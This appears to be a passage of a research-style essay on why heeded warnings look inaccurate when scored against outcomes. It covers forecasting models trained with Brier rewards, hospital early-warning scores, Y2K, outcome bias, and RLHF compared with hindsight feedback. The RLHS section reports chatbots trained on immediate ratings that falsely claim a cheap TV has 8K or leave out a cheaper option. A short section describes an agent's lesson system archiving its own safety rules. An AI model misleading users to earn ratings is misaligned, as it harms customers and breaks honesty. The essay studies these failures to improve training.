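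The gains appeared with all five proper scoring rules that Turtel and colleagues tested in their later comparison. They trained the model GPT-OSS-120B separately with each rule, which lowered its Brier score from 0.186 to between 0.165 and 0.173. Ye and colleagues trained a model to search for its own evidence and to forecast the same event on several dates. On one set of questions, many with more than two possible answers, its Brier score fell from 0.731 to 0.626.

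In all three projects, the events had already happened when the model made its forecasts, and the researchers hid the later news from it. *FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained models on events that had not yet happened. Every evening at 8:00, the system collects 500 questions that should be settled by the next day, and a model makes four forecasts for each. At 8:30 the next evening, the system looks up the answers and scores the forecasts with the sign-reversed Brier score. It discards questions whose answers are not yet available, which were about 36% of the total over five days. Over eight days, the three small models trained this way became more accurate and better calibrated, meaning that their probabilities came closer to how often the events happened.

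All four projects score forecasts against the actual outcome, but a warning can defeat itself only if somebody sees it in time to act. In three of the projects nobody could, because the events were already over. FutureWorld's forecasts come before the event, but its training loop stores them until the answers arrive and has no step that passes them to anyone else. Publishing the forecasts would not affect some of the outcomes, such as whether the highest temperature in Dallas will be 84–85°F on a given day. But FutureWorld's benchmark also asks for the price of hogs, which a widely read forecast might well change.

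*Future-as-Label* describes real-world outcomes as "independent of the model", which is true of the outcomes in its training data. The rewards therefore suit the way these researchers use them.

A forecaster trained on past news may still give the wrong number to someone who wants advice. Suppose engineers are reported to have found cracks in a dam. Such cracks are usually repaired, so the dams in these stories rarely collapse, and the model rightly learns to give a low probability. But this is the risk given the usual response, which is closer to b than to a. An engineer who took it as a reason to skip the repair would be making the same mistake as the storage owner who took 42.5% to be her risk if she did nothing. In the comparison of scoring rules, the trained models gave low probabilities more often than the untrained one. This shift was probably justified, because only 27% of the events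 in their training data had happened and the models' calibration improved. In a log of heeded storage warnings, only 5% of the events would have happened.

The forecasts would have an audience if developers trained their forecasters on the results of advice that people had received. Turtel and colleagues write in *Future-as-Label* that feedback loops in deployment are "under active exploration", but they did not evaluate any. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2025) argues for much larger training runs and for building forecasting skill into general-purpose AI agents, partly because better predictions can lead to better actions. It also calls for research on self-fulfilling forecasts, giving the example of an AI system that unsettles investors by predicting a recession.

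### Missing evidence

No published experiment seems to have trained an adviser to match outcomes while its users were averting the harm. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, reaches a similar conclusion about forecasts that influence events in general. It notes that forecasts can have this influence in markets, but that existing evaluations "do not yet establish reflexive effects". The gradient and the two-draft example are therefore predictions about what such training would do. A fairly inexpensive simulation could test them. The experimenter would set the risks and thresholds of artificial owners, then count how often the trained model still gives a clear warning in time.

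There is one anecdote, but it is unverified and involves a different reward. *Teaching an AI Agent What Harm Means* (Bob, 2026), a blog post written in the voice of an AI coding agent, describes a system that guided the agent's work with about 200 written lessons, such as checking claims before publishing them. The system automatically archived lessons whose removal did not change the grades of the agent's work sessions. The grades measured how much the agent produced and whether it had chosen the right tasks. A lesson that prevents a disaster adds nothing to output and may slow the work slightly, so according to the post the system was gradually archiving its own safety rules.

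The remedy was to add a grade for harm, which required examples of harm. A search of 90 days of records found 30 incidents, but the first automatic detector for one type, changes that broke the software's automated tests, was right in only 4 of 338 detections. There is also no evidence that the new grades rescued a safety rule, because the four lessons they saved from being archived, according to the post, had by its own account only moved from "promote" to "keep".

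## Medical early-warning models that look worse because they work

Hospitals have used warning models for years, and medical researchers have studied the scoring error that arises when people heed warnings more closely than anyone else. The models estimate a patient's risk of some bad event from the medical record, and many alert staff when the risk is high. Developers usually fit them to old records instead of rewarding them for accurate predictions, so training doesn't teach them to withhold warnings. But hospitals decide whether to keep, refit or drop a model by comparing its predictions with what happened, so a misleading score can still lead them to drop or wrongly refit a good model.

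Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, explain the error with a hypothetical model for septic shock, the collapse in blood pressure that can follow a severe infection. The model forecasts whether infected patients on a general ward will develop low blood pressure within six hours. It rates one patient as high-risk, the doctors immediately give fluids and hydrocortisone, a steroid, and the patient's blood pressure holds. When the hospital later checks the model, it finds fewer cases of low blood pressure among high-risk patients than the model predicted, so the model seems to overestimate risk.

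Balcarcel and colleagues point out that the models whose warnings lead to the most successful treatments might end up with the lowest measured accuracy, and that doctors might then stop trusting them.

### How far measured accuracy can fall

Researchers mostly judge these models on discrimination, which is how well a model separates patients who will have the event from patients who won't. The usual measure is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that the model gave a higher risk to a random patient who had the event than to a random patient who didn't. A perfect model scores 1, and guessing scores 0.5.

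A second measure, the AUPR (area under the precision-recall curve), is roughly the average precision across all levels of recall. Precision is the share of alerts that turn out to be right, and recall is the share of events that the model flagged in advance. Random guessing gives an AUPR equal to the share of patients who have the event, so 0.36 can be respectable if the event is rare.

Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, a preprint from June, tested how far successful treatment could lower both measures. They took a published model that uses electronic health records and changed the records without changing the model:

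1. If the model flagged a patient who had received no intervention, they relabelled the patient as treated with a fixed probability, the intervention frequency.
2. If a relabelled patient had had the bad outcome, they erased it with another fixed probability, the intervention effectiveness.
3. They scored the model's original predictions against the new labels.

If both probabilities were one half, for example, a quarter of the bad outcomes among flagged but untreated patients would disappear.

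With the original labels, the model had an AUROC of 0.86 and an AUPR of 0.36. As the two probabilities rose towards 1, the AUROC fell to 0.24 and the AUPR to 0.00, although the model's predictions did not change.

An AUROC of 0.24 is much worse than guessing. It means that in about three out of four pairs of one patient who had the event and one who stayed well, the model had given the higher risk to the one who stayed well. The relabelling had removed events from the top of the model's ranking, and most of the remaining events were lower down, so low scores now seemed to go with bad outcomes.

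In the notation of the storage example, the intervention frequency is the heeding rate h and the effectiveness is (a − b)/a. The event rate among flagged patients who would otherwise have gone untreated is therefore again a − h(a − b).

The lowest figures assume that doctors act on nearly every alert and that the treatment nearly always works, which is rare in medicine. Ansari and colleagues also ran a simulation with a million patients and a hundred clinicians. When the treatment rate rose by 16 percentage points, the model's measured recall was about 40% too low and its measured precision about 65% too low. But the simulated treatment cut the log-odds of the event by 10 on average, enough to turn an even chance into about 1 in 22,000. A weaker treatment would distort the measurements less. The size of the distortion in a typical hospital remains unclear.

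### Refitting the model to its own results

A hospital that thinks its model has started to overestimate risk may want to refit it to the latest records. Suppose the model covers 1,000 similar patients a year, each with a 40% risk of an event without treatment and a 10% risk with it. Doctors treat them all if the model's risk estimate is 20% or more. Every year, the hospital refits the model to that year's results.

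| Year | Model's estimate | Alerts | Events | Estimate after refitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | Yes | 100 | 10% |
| 2 | 10% | No | 400 | 40% |
| 3 | 40% | Yes | 100 | 10% |
| 4 | 10% | No | 400 | 40% |

The hospital averages 250 events a year over the cycle, compared with 100 if it had never changed the model. Each refit corrects a mismatch between the estimate and the records, but leaves the model wrong about the following year. The harm comes from using patients' risk with treatment to decide whether to treat them.

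Using more data slows the cycle but doesn't end it. If the hospital refitted the model to all its records, including one year from before the alerts began, the estimate would fall to 17.5% after three years of successful treatment. The alerts would stop in year 4 and in every third year after that, and the hospital would average 200 events a year in the long run.

*Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (Liley, Emerson and colleagues, 2021) calls this practice naive updating and compares it to reassessing the risk of flu after an earlier assessment has led to widespread vaccination. Flu then looks much less dangerous, so the new assessment could suggest that people no longer need the vaccine.

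Their main theorem covers smooth reactions, where a slightly higher score leads to slightly more treatment. If each refit is perfect and the patients stay the same, the estimates either settle on one value or end up alternating between two, depending on how steeply the risk falls as the score rises.

For the storage firms with evenly spread thresholds, the estimates settle. The firms' average risk after a report of r is 0.8 − 0.75r, so a model that starts at 0.8 and is always one refit behind would give 0.20, 0.65, 0.31, 0.57 and 0.38, gradually approaching the fixed point of 0.457. If the slope at the fixed point were steeper than −1, the swings would continue indefinitely. The theorem doesn't apply to the hospital in the table, which has a sharp threshold, but its estimates also keep swinging between two values.

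Even when the estimates settle on a fixed point, the final model may not direct treatment to where it does the most good. Liley and colleagues give an example in which different scores lead to a slightly lower event rate, 42.3% instead of 42.8%, for the same total cost of intervention.

Naive updating can also make a hospital reject a better model. In one simulation, a crude first model sorted patients into two risk groups, and its estimates were off by 12.4 percentage points on average. A more flexible second model would have been off by only 5.6 points if nobody had acted on the first one. Because doctors did act on it, the second model's measured error was 19.7 points, and a hospital that compared this with 12.4 would have kept the worse model.

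Liley and colleagues credit earlier researchers with raising the issue, including Lenert, Matheny and Walsh, whose 2019 paper is titled *Prognostic models will be victims of their own success, unless...*. One proposed remedy, which Ansari and colleagues trace to that paper, is to give the model the doctors' treatment as an extra input. This works only if treated and untreated patients are alike after accounting for the model's other inputs. They seldom are, because doctors tend to treat the patients who worry them most. Treatment is then associated with higher risk in the data, so the model may raise its risk estimate for patients whom treatment has made safer.

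Refitting does different damage when a pessimistic forecast leads doctors to withhold treatment. In another example from Balcarcel and colleagues, a model gives a stem-cell transplant patient with severe lung failure a 9% chance of survival. The hospital reserves ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, for patients with at least a 10% chance. The patient dies without it, as do others like him, and the refitted model eventually puts their chance of survival at 0%. The forecast is self-fulfilling, so the records contain no error to notice, whereas the hospital in the table would at least see that its estimates were badly off every year.

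### A national score in Scotland

SPARRA (Scottish Patients At Risk of Re-admission and Admission), a score used in Scotland since 2006, is exposed to this problem. It estimates a person's risk of an emergency hospital admission in the next 12 months. Public Health Scotland calculates version 3 every month for almost the entire population, and family doctors can look up the scores and arrange extra care for patients at high risk.

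Liley, Bohner and colleagues (2024), in *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission*, built version 4 of their tool from the records of about 4.8 million residents between 2013 and 2018. Doctors had access to version 3 throughout those years. Suppose a condition gives patients a high version 3 score, so their doctors follow them closely and keep many of them out of hospital. The condition may then look harmless in the records used to fit version 4. If version 4 simply replaced version 3, these patients would get lower scores and might lose the extra care that had protected them.

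Liley and colleagues describe this as a potential hazard and don't claim to have measured it. Nearly every doctor in Scotland could see version 3, so no one could assess how the health system would have behaved without it. The usual accuracy tests don't help much, because the records held back for testing came from the same period and contained the same effects of version 3. On those records, version 4 had an AUROC of 0.799, against 0.781 for version 3.

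They also fitted a model to data from 2014 and found no significant loss of accuracy when they tested it on later dates up to 2017. This suggests that changes in patients and care didn't make the model much less accurate. The test can't rule out that the scores influenced admissions, because version 3 was available at the beginning and the end of the test.

They propose showing doctors the higher of the two scores. That way, no patient's score would fall just because version 3 had worked, but discrimination and calibration would be slightly worse. Some false alarms would result, because a patient whose underlying risk really had fallen since version 3 would keep the old, higher score. Anyone building a version 5 would also have to account for how doctors had responded to the combined score.

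### What it means if a model stays accurate

Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, prove that a model that is well calibrated before deployment and stays so afterwards is useless for deciding whom to treat.

The setting is deliberately simple, with patients divided into two groups by a single feature, such as whether a tumour grows fast or slowly. Before the prediction model is deployed, the hospital treats everybody or nobody. Afterwards, it treats only the group whose predicted probability is above a threshold.

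Suppose the model gives one group a risk of 40%. If it is well calibrated both on the old records and after deployment, 40% of that group had the event under the old treatment policy and 40% have it under the new one, so the group's event rate hasn't changed. Either the patients get the same treatment as before, or their new treatment doesn't affect their event rate. The same reasoning applies to the other group, so the model has neither prevented nor caused any events overall.

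For the storage assistant, this would mean that 80% of the systems still failed after it started reporting its figure of 0.8, because the owners ignored the figure or the repair didn't work.

The theorem doesn't work in reverse, because poor calibration after deployment may mean that the model helped patients, harmed them, or was poor to begin with. Van Amsterdam and colleagues leave more complicated models to future work, and the conclusion might need weakening for those models. A model with many inputs gives the same risk to many different patients, so treatment could help some and harm others without changing the group's event rate. A model that changes no treatment can still be useful for other purposes, such as planning beds.

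A model's discrimination can rise or fall when the model helps patients. In the simple setting, van Amsterdam and colleagues work out what a change in AUROC implies when the model predicts a harmful event and the hospital treats the high-risk group.

| Before deployment | What deployment changes | AUROC | Effect on patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody had treatment | The high-risk group gets it | Falls | Fewer events |
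| Nobody had treatment | The high-risk group gets it | Rises | More events |
| Everybody had treatment | The low-risk group loses it | Falls | More events |
| Everybody had treatment | The low-risk group loses it | Rises | Fewer events |

Only one group's treatment changes in each case, so the AUROC shows whether that group's outcomes moved closer to the other group's or further away. The septic-shock model belongs in the first row if the ward had not been treating such patients before. Treatment brings the high-risk group's outcomes closer to the low-risk group's, which makes the two groups harder to tell apart and lowers the AUROC. Van Amsterdam and colleagues call this "beneficial self-defeating" and warn that a hospital might withdraw the model because of the drop. They recommend the table only for checking models that hospitals have already deployed without a proper evaluation.

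A rising AUROC can be just as misleading as a falling one. In one example, a hospital wants to spare some patients with terminal cancer the side effects of radiotherapy, so it gives the treatment only to those with the longest predicted survival. These patients have slow-growing tumours, but fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withholds it from the patients it would have helped. They die sooner, which widens the survival gap between the groups and makes the model look more accurate.

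According to van Amsterdam and colleagues, guidance from medicines regulators in the United States and the European Union calls for monitoring models after deployment, but mostly their predictive performance. A regulator who relied on predictive performance alone could approve of the radiotherapy model and worry about the septic-shock model.

### Accuracy on old records

Tests on records from before deployment avoid the problem of averted harm, because no alert had yet influenced the outcomes, but they don't show how much harm the alerts will prevent. *Performance metrics for intervention-triggering prediction models do not reflect an expected reduction* (Schuler, Bhardwaj and Liu, 2020) compares two imaginary models that each flag 100 patients who go on to have the event and miss another 100, so both have a recall of 50%. One model flags patients who are already too ill for treatment to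 help, and the other flags patients whom treatment could help. If treatment prevents half of the events in the second group, the second model can prevent 50 events and the first none.

Accuracy is a better guide if the treatment cuts everybody's risk by the same proportion, because a model with more correct alerts then prevents more events. If the treatment works half the time, for example, a model with 100 correct alerts prevents 50 events and one with 80 prevents 40. If the reduction in risk could vary between patients, the number of correct alerts on old records is only an upper limit on the number of events the alerts could prevent.

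Many hospital models are even harder to test because they produce a new estimate every hour or so. An alert at noon may lead to treatment that changes the patient's condition at one o'clock, and therefore the next estimate. Old records contain only what happened without that treatment, so they can't show how the later alerts would have turned out. Schuler and colleagues conclude that, without data from actual interventions, tests on old records often measure nothing meaningful, need strong assumptions or give only a best case.

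### Telling success from deterioration

A fall in accuracy doesn't show that a hospital's model is working, because models also deteriorate for ordinary reasons and the result can look very similar. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) describes several cases, including models for kidney injury that were fitted to US veterans' hospital records from 2003 and tested on patients admitted up to 2012. The AUROC stayed at about 0.75, but the models increasingly overestimated the risk as the rate of kidney injury fell from 7.7% to 6.2%. The patients' ages, illnesses and medicines had changed too. These appear to have been research models applied to past records. If so, no doctor acted on their predictions, and the drift must have had other causes.

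EuroSCORE, which predicts deaths in hospital after heart surgery, drifted even further. Researchers tested it on 317,292 operations performed in Great Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011. Over that period, the predicted death rate rose from 5.6% to 7.6%, while the actual rate fell from 4.1% to 2.8%. Surgeons may have acted on some of the scores, but improvements in anaesthesia, surgery and aftercare could have produced much of the gap by themselves. A growing overestimate is therefore weak evidence that a model has prevented harm.

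The patients who received no alert are more informative. Ansari and colleagues show that preventing harm does not change one common measure, the negative predictive value, which is the share of patients without an alert who have no event. This holds if the model influences treatment only through its alerts, because patients without an alert then get the same care they would have had without the model.

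| | Before deployment | Alerts prevent 80 events | Model has deteriorated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Events among 200 patients with an alert | 100 | 20 | 20 |
| Events among 800 patients without an alert | 40 | 40 | 120 |
| Precision | 50% | 10% | 10% |
| Negative predictive value | 95% | 95% | 85% |
| Total events | 140 | 60 | 140 |

Precision drops to 10% in both of the later columns, so a hospital that looked only at its alerts couldn't tell the two situations apart. The deteriorated model now misses many events, which appear among the patients it didn't flag.

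This check can fail in both directions. If doctors relax when a patient has no alert, events among those patients could increase even though the model is as accurate as before. Negative predictive value could also stay stable even if the alerts prevented nothing. For example, a new treatment for all the hospital's sickest patients would lower their event rate whether or not the model flagged them, and the model's estimates would then be too high.

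The hospital therefore also needs to know what doctors did after each alert. Balcarcel and colleagues suggest recording how consistently doctors follow a model's recommendations, for example on preventing kidney injury. If doctors usually ignored the alerts, or would have given the same patients the same treatment anyway, the alerts can't have prevented much harm and the model has probably become less accurate. If doctors usually acted on the alerts, the model may look less accurate because it helped prevent the harm it predicted. But doctors can also follow useless alerts, just as the firms with healthy storage paid for repairs they didn't need. Success is a more plausible explanation if trials have shown that the treatment works.

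If the alerts are causing the overestimate, it should appear when the hospital switches them on and be largest on the wards that respond to them most. An overestimate that was already growing, or that is just as large on wards where nobody reads the alerts, suggests a change in the patients or their care. Comparing flagged patients who were treated with those who weren't is less reliable, because doctors may have had good reasons for leaving some untreated.

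The total number of events matters most to patients, but it is hard to interpret. In the example, it falls from 140 to 60 when the alerts work and stays at 140 when the model deteriorates. In a real hospital, it might fall because of the season or a new policy. Even if the model is accurate, the total might not fall, because doctors don't trust the model or have no effective treatment. Van Amsterdam and colleagues therefore regard comparisons of outcomes before and after deployment as a poor substitute for a trial that gives the model to randomly chosen caregivers.

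In their work on naive updating, Liley and colleagues expect hospitals will generally have to observe patients more often to be sure why a model has become inaccurate. If staff recorded a patient's condition again after treatment, the hospital could see whether the risk had fallen between the alert and the outcome. Otherwise it would have to withhold alerts from some patients at random, or estimate statistically how many events the extra treatment had prevented.

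## How people rate a warning after the harm has been averted

Many developers reward AI systems with people's ratings instead of an automatic score. The usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), collects people's judgements of a model's answers and trains the model to give answers that people would rate highly. In the storage example, the owner knows that she paid for a repair, which the log doesn't record. She may conclude that the week was quiet because of the repair or that she paid 25 for nothing, and what she has seen is consistent with both.

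### The year-2000 repairs

The year-2000 problem is the best-known example of the preparedness paradox, in which a precaution's success makes the danger look small. Many older computer programs stored years as two digits, so they would have read 2000 as 1900. By common estimates, companies and governments spent several hundred billion dollars finding and repairing them. Very little of importance failed on 1 January 2000, and many people decided that the alarm had been exaggerated.

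There is good evidence that the Y2K repairs prevented some harm. When programmers set the clock forward on copies of systems, many of them failed. Some faults were missed. In Sheffield, England, a date error made a hospital computer miscalculate the risk of Down's syndrome for more than 150 pregnant women. Other faults would probably have hurt people too if nobody had looked for them.

Italy, Russia and South Korea started late and spent much less, yet they also had few serious failures. Many small businesses waited to see what broke, and most of them avoided serious trouble too. These countries and businesses are the closest thing to an untreated group, but they make a poor comparison because late starters could use software that programmers elsewhere had already repaired, and some had fewer old systems.

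Most likely, the repairs averted serious harm in some systems, but much of the money went to programs that would have kept working anyway or been cheap to fix afterwards. Nobody knows how much was spent on each, so a person asked to rate the whole effort has little evidence for a judgment.

### Judging a decision by how it turned out

Even people who know the risks judge a decision partly by its result. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, asked 20 students to rate medical decisions on a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a physician performs a heart operation that would relieve a man's pain and add five years to his life expectancy but kills 8% of patients. The students rated this decision 0.85 on average if the man survived and −0.05 if he died, although the physician had the same information both times. Across seven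 matched pairs of cases, a good outcome raised the rating by 0.70.

Baron and Hershey asked eight of the students afterwards whether outcomes ought to count. Seven said no, but their ratings showed the bias too.

Twenty students is a small sample, but a larger study found the same effect. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the heart-operation case online with 692 people, each of whom saw only one version. The average rating was 1.78 after a success and 0.68 after a death. Unlike the original students, most of these participants thought that the outcome should count. Only 44 people said that it shouldn't, and their average ratings still differed, at 1.71 after a success and 0.96 after a death.

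Using the outcome is sometimes reasonable because, as Baron and Hershey point out, someone who doesn't know what the decision maker knew can learn something from the result. The storage owner is in that position, since she can't see the evidence behind the assistant's warning. But because she made the repair, she can learn very little from the quiet week about whether that evidence was good.

Neither experiment included a warning that somebody heeded, so it's unclear whether outcome bias would raise or lower the rating of one. The owner might rate the assistant highly because she kept her data, or poorly because the predicted failure never happened and she paid for a repair. Either way, she would probably give the same rating to an assistant that had wrongly warned her that healthy disks were about to fail.

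People can also judge an adviser harshly for doing nothing when that was the right decision. In a second experiment, Baron and Hershey described a woman with a 5% chance of having a cancer that needed immediate treatment only if its probability was at least 20%. The available test was too inaccurate to raise the probability that far, so the physician was right to skip it. On a scale from −30 to 30, people rated the decision to skip the test −1.0 if the woman turned out to be healthy and −9.3 if she had cancer. Training an adviser on ratings like these would give it a reason to recommend too many precautions, whereas the right-or-wrong reward gave the storage assistant a reason to stay silent.

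Their third experiment comes closest to averted harm, because participants learned what would have happened otherwise. In one case, a man takes $200 for certain instead of an 80% chance of $300. People rated his choice at 15.1 if they learned that the gamble would have paid nothing, and at 9.3 if they learned that it would have paid $300. The difference averaged 5.03 over four such pairs, compared with 9.91 for outcomes that really happened.

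Baron and Hershey count this as a bias too, since everybody knew the odds and the man could not have known how the gamble would end. The finding is mildly encouraging for warnings, because people give a cautious choice more credit when they learn what it spared someone. But telling them is difficult. Baron and Hershey note that they could not have run this experiment with medical decisions, because the outcome of the other choice is usually unknown.

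People can mistake a near miss for a success. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008), Dillon and Tinsley had participants evaluate the manager of a spacecraft project that succeeded, failed or escaped failure by luck. Participants rated the lucky manager much like the successful one and well above the one whose mission failed. In another task, with a simulated Mars rover, people who knew about earlier near misses were more willing to take a risk.

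Luck prevents the harm in a near miss, and a precaution prevents it when harm is averted, but the two look the same afterwards. Suppose a second assistant had not warned about any of the hundred risky storage systems. About 20 of the owners would have had no failure and no reason to complain about the assistant. Some of them might have rated it above the assistant whose warning cost owners 25 each.

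### False alarms and trust

A warning is a false alarm only if the harm would not have happened even if everyone had ignored it. An owner who made the repair the assistant warned her about can't tell whether the warning was a false alarm. If she trusts the assistant less after a week in which nothing goes wrong, she may be penalizing it for a warning that prevented harm.

Tornado warnings show how people react to genuine false alarms, because taking shelter doesn't affect whether a tornado arrives. About three quarters of tornado warnings in the United States have been false alarms.

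In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, Simmons and Sutter (2009) compared American tornadoes between 1986 and 2004. Tornadoes killed 12% to 29% more people and injured 14% to 32% more in areas where the false-alarm rate was one standard deviation higher. This is what we would expect if false alarms taught people to ignore warnings, but casualty records don't include who took shelter.

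Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019) reached a different conclusion in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, which draws on four surveys of more than 4,000 people in the southeastern United States. A county's actual false-alarm rate did not predict whether its residents took protective action. Residents also misjudged the rate, and those who thought it was high were more likely to say they sheltered.

The casualty data measure real harm, but researchers have to infer people's behaviour from them, and the surveys rely on what people say they do. Together they make it doubtful that every false alarm reduces trust, though some loss in some places remains plausible. Neither result applies directly to the storage owner. A family spends perhaps half an hour in the basement after a tornado warning, but the owner has paid for a repair and may want to know what she got for it.

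### Whether voters reward prevention

Voters judge disaster prevention without seeing much of it. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) found that American voters reward the president's party for disaster relief but not for disaster preparedness. Healy and Malhotra also estimated that a dollar spent on preparedness saves about $15 in future damage. Between 1985 and 2004, the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and only $195 million on preparedness.

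Healy and Malhotra analyzed the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. They compared each county's vote with its votes in other years, after allowing for national swings, to see how it changed with federal spending there. They also repeated the analysis leaving out one election at a time. The estimated effect of preparedness spending on the vote was never clearly different from zero, and in four of these five checks it was slightly negative.

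One proposed explanation is that voters can't observe the damage a disaster would have done without preparation, while people who receive relief can see the payment. But most relief also goes directly to individuals, and it makes the news and arrives while the president who approved it is still in office. A flood barrier may not prevent any damage until a later president's term. The election results can't separate these explanations, so they are weak evidence about how voters respond to averted harm in particular.

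In *The Politics of Disaster Prevention* (2024), Gilens, Mendelberg and Short dispute the idea that voters don't value prevention. In their 2021 survey of 2,932 Americans, 69% wanted the government to put prevention ahead of relief, and 20% wanted the reverse. Most respondents with little trust in government also preferred prevention. Arguments for relief only slightly weakened the preference for prevention. The survey also described a governor seeking re-election and varied what the governor had spent on disasters. Respondents rewarded spending on prevention more than spending on relief.

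Gilens and colleagues suggest that real voters seldom hear about preparedness spending and so can't reward it. Similarly, Route Fifty's *Why People Resist Disaster Preparedness Spending* (2021) describes a study that found people oppose such spending because they lack information or misunderstand its advantages over relief, not because they have never lived through a disaster.

The two sets of findings are compatible, because people taking the survey were told what the governor had done and voters in an election are not. People might therefore credit a precaution once somebody explains it. But respondents weren't asked whether they would credit a particular governor for preventing a flood, which is harder than approving of prevention in general. They also give up nothing by approving of prevention in a survey. Gilens and colleagues partly meet that objection by showing that ballot measures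 on disaster prevention passed about as often as other ballot measures.

### Rating advice after its consequences

A developer can give raters more information than voters get. In hindsight feedback, an evaluator rates advice after seeing its real or simulated consequences. In *RLHS* (short for reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation), Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) used simulated consequences to train chatbots that advise customers.

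In ordinary RLHF, people often rate a conversation as soon as it ends. They have to guess how the advice will turn out, and the chatbot has just told them what to expect. The chatbot can therefore earn a high rating by making a bad choice sound good. In one example, a customer wants a television with 8K resolution. A chatbot trained on immediate ratings falsely tells him that the cheapest set has it, and he buys that one.

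Liang and colleagues added two steps before the rating. A simulated customer first decides what to buy, and then a language model works out whether the purchase meets the customer's needs. Whether it does depends on the product's real features rather than the chatbot's claims, so exaggeration no longer improves the chatbot's rating.

They tried this in three settings: an online shop, restaurant recommendations and advice on choosing a course. In each conversation, there are three options with different prices and features. The chatbot can see all the features, but the customer has to ask. Liang and colleagues measured how well things went for the customer on this scale:

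| What the customer does | Utility |
|---|---|
| Chooses nothing | 0 |
| Chooses an option that lacks the required feature | −1 |
| Chooses an option that has the required feature | Lowest price of any suitable option, divided by the price paid |

If two suitable televisions cost $1,438 and $1,860, for example, buying the cheaper one scores 1 and buying the dearer one scores 0.77.

In the shop, immediate ratings raised customers' satisfaction with the chatbot but lowered their utility. With these ratings, one small model, Llama-2-7B, had an average satisfaction of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1 and an average customer utility of −0.71. With hindsight ratings, satisfaction fell to 0.41, but utility rose to 0.18. Immediate ratings also raised satisfaction and lowered utility in the restaurant and course settings, and hindsight ratings again improved utility.

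The raters in training were language models, so Liang and colleagues also tested the results on 200 people. Each person shopped with one of two versions of another small model, Llama-3-8B, and rated it right after deciding and again after any news about the purchase. Buyers could then keep the item or return it, which gave the regret rate.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
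|---|---|---|
| First rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Second rating (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first ratings are almost the same, so a developer who collected only those would not know that one chatbot was misleading its customers. The settings are simple, since a television, for example, either has 8K resolution or doesn't, but the difference in utility is large.

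A storage assistant could falsely reassure its owner that her failing disks are fine. She would be happy with that answer at the time, so ordinary feedback would reward it. With hindsight feedback, she would rate the answer after losing her data, which removes much of the incentive to offer false comfort.

### What the rater still doesn't see

Hindsight feedback shows the rater what happened after the advice, but not what would have happened without it. In the study with 200 people, buyers learned whether their purchase met the requirement, but people who bought nothing learned nothing more. Suppose a chatbot correctly tells a customer that none of the three televisions has 8K resolution, and he leaves the shop. Like the storage owner after a quiet week, he has no new information when he gives his second rating.

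Liang and colleagues report a similar failure. A customer needed a dishwasher with adjustable racks. The shop had one for $950 and another for $770, but a chatbot trained with hindsight mentioned only the first. The customer bought it and got what he had asked for, so he had no reason to complain unless he learned about the cheaper machine.

Another version tested, called oracle hindsight, gives the rater full information about the outcome. This works in a shop because the features of unsold products are still on record. Once an owner has repaired a storage system, though, there is no record of whether it would have failed without the repair.

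Warnings fare better on the utility scale than in the ratings. A customer who leaves without buying scores 0, compared with −1 for a bad purchase, so a chatbot trained directly on utility could gain by warning people off. But a single 0 could mean either that the chatbot saved the customer from a bad television or that it scared him away from a good one.

### Comparing two simulated conversations

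The training method that Liang and colleagues used may avoid this problem. This is an inference from their design, as they did not test the method on averted harm.

Each simulated rater compares two conversations. The rater visits two shops that stock the same three options, talks to a chatbot in each, and picks the shop with the better service. Suppose the first chatbot warns that no television in the shop has 8K resolution, and the second claims that one does. The first chatbot's customer buys nothing, and the second's buys a television that doesn't meet his needs. A rater who sees both outcomes can tell from the second what the warning prevented.

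A developer could do the same with the storage assistant. The assistant would draft two messages to a simulated owner, one with a clear warning and one without, and the simulation would play out what happens after each, starting from the same disk. Each draft would have its own outcome, whereas in the earlier example with two drafts, the algorithm scored both forecasts against one real outcome, which the warning had already changed.

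With the risks from the storage example, a hundred such pairs would come out roughly like this:

| | Pairs | Who ends up better off |
|---|---|---|
| Only the unwarned owner has a failure | 75 | The warned owner |
| Neither owner has a failure | 20 | The unwarned owner, who paid for no repair |
| Both owners have a failure | 5 | The unwarned owner, who paid for no repair |

A rater who always chose the better result would prefer the warning in 75 of 100 pairs. If the disks were healthy, the same rater would prefer silence almost every time, because the warned owner would have paid for an unnecessary repair. The comparison can therefore distinguish averted harm from a real false alarm, at least on average, which neither the log nor the owner could do.

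Counting only which message wins would be misleading when disasters are rare. Suppose the risk of failure is 10%, and a repair costing 5 removes it completely. The repair is worth making because it prevents an expected loss of 10. But the warned owner is better off in only 10 pairs out of 100, so the rater would usually favour silence. The developer would have to show the rater many simulated outcomes for each message, or record how much better one result was than the other.

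The two drafts also have to differ. An assistant that has learned not to warn may leave the warning out of both, and then there is nothing to compare. The developer could solve this by adding a draft that includes the warning.

The accuracy of the simulation is a harder problem. Liang and colleagues tried replacing their large simulator with the chatbot's own smaller model, and utility fell only from 0.18 to 0.12. But that simulator only had to check whether a product had a certain feature. A simulator for the storage firm would need data on how often disks fail when nobody repairs them. If the developer built it from the records of owners who had heeded warnings, it would estimate an unwarned owner's risk at 5% instead of 80%, and the warning would look like a waste of money.

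## Scoring a warning against cases where it was withheld

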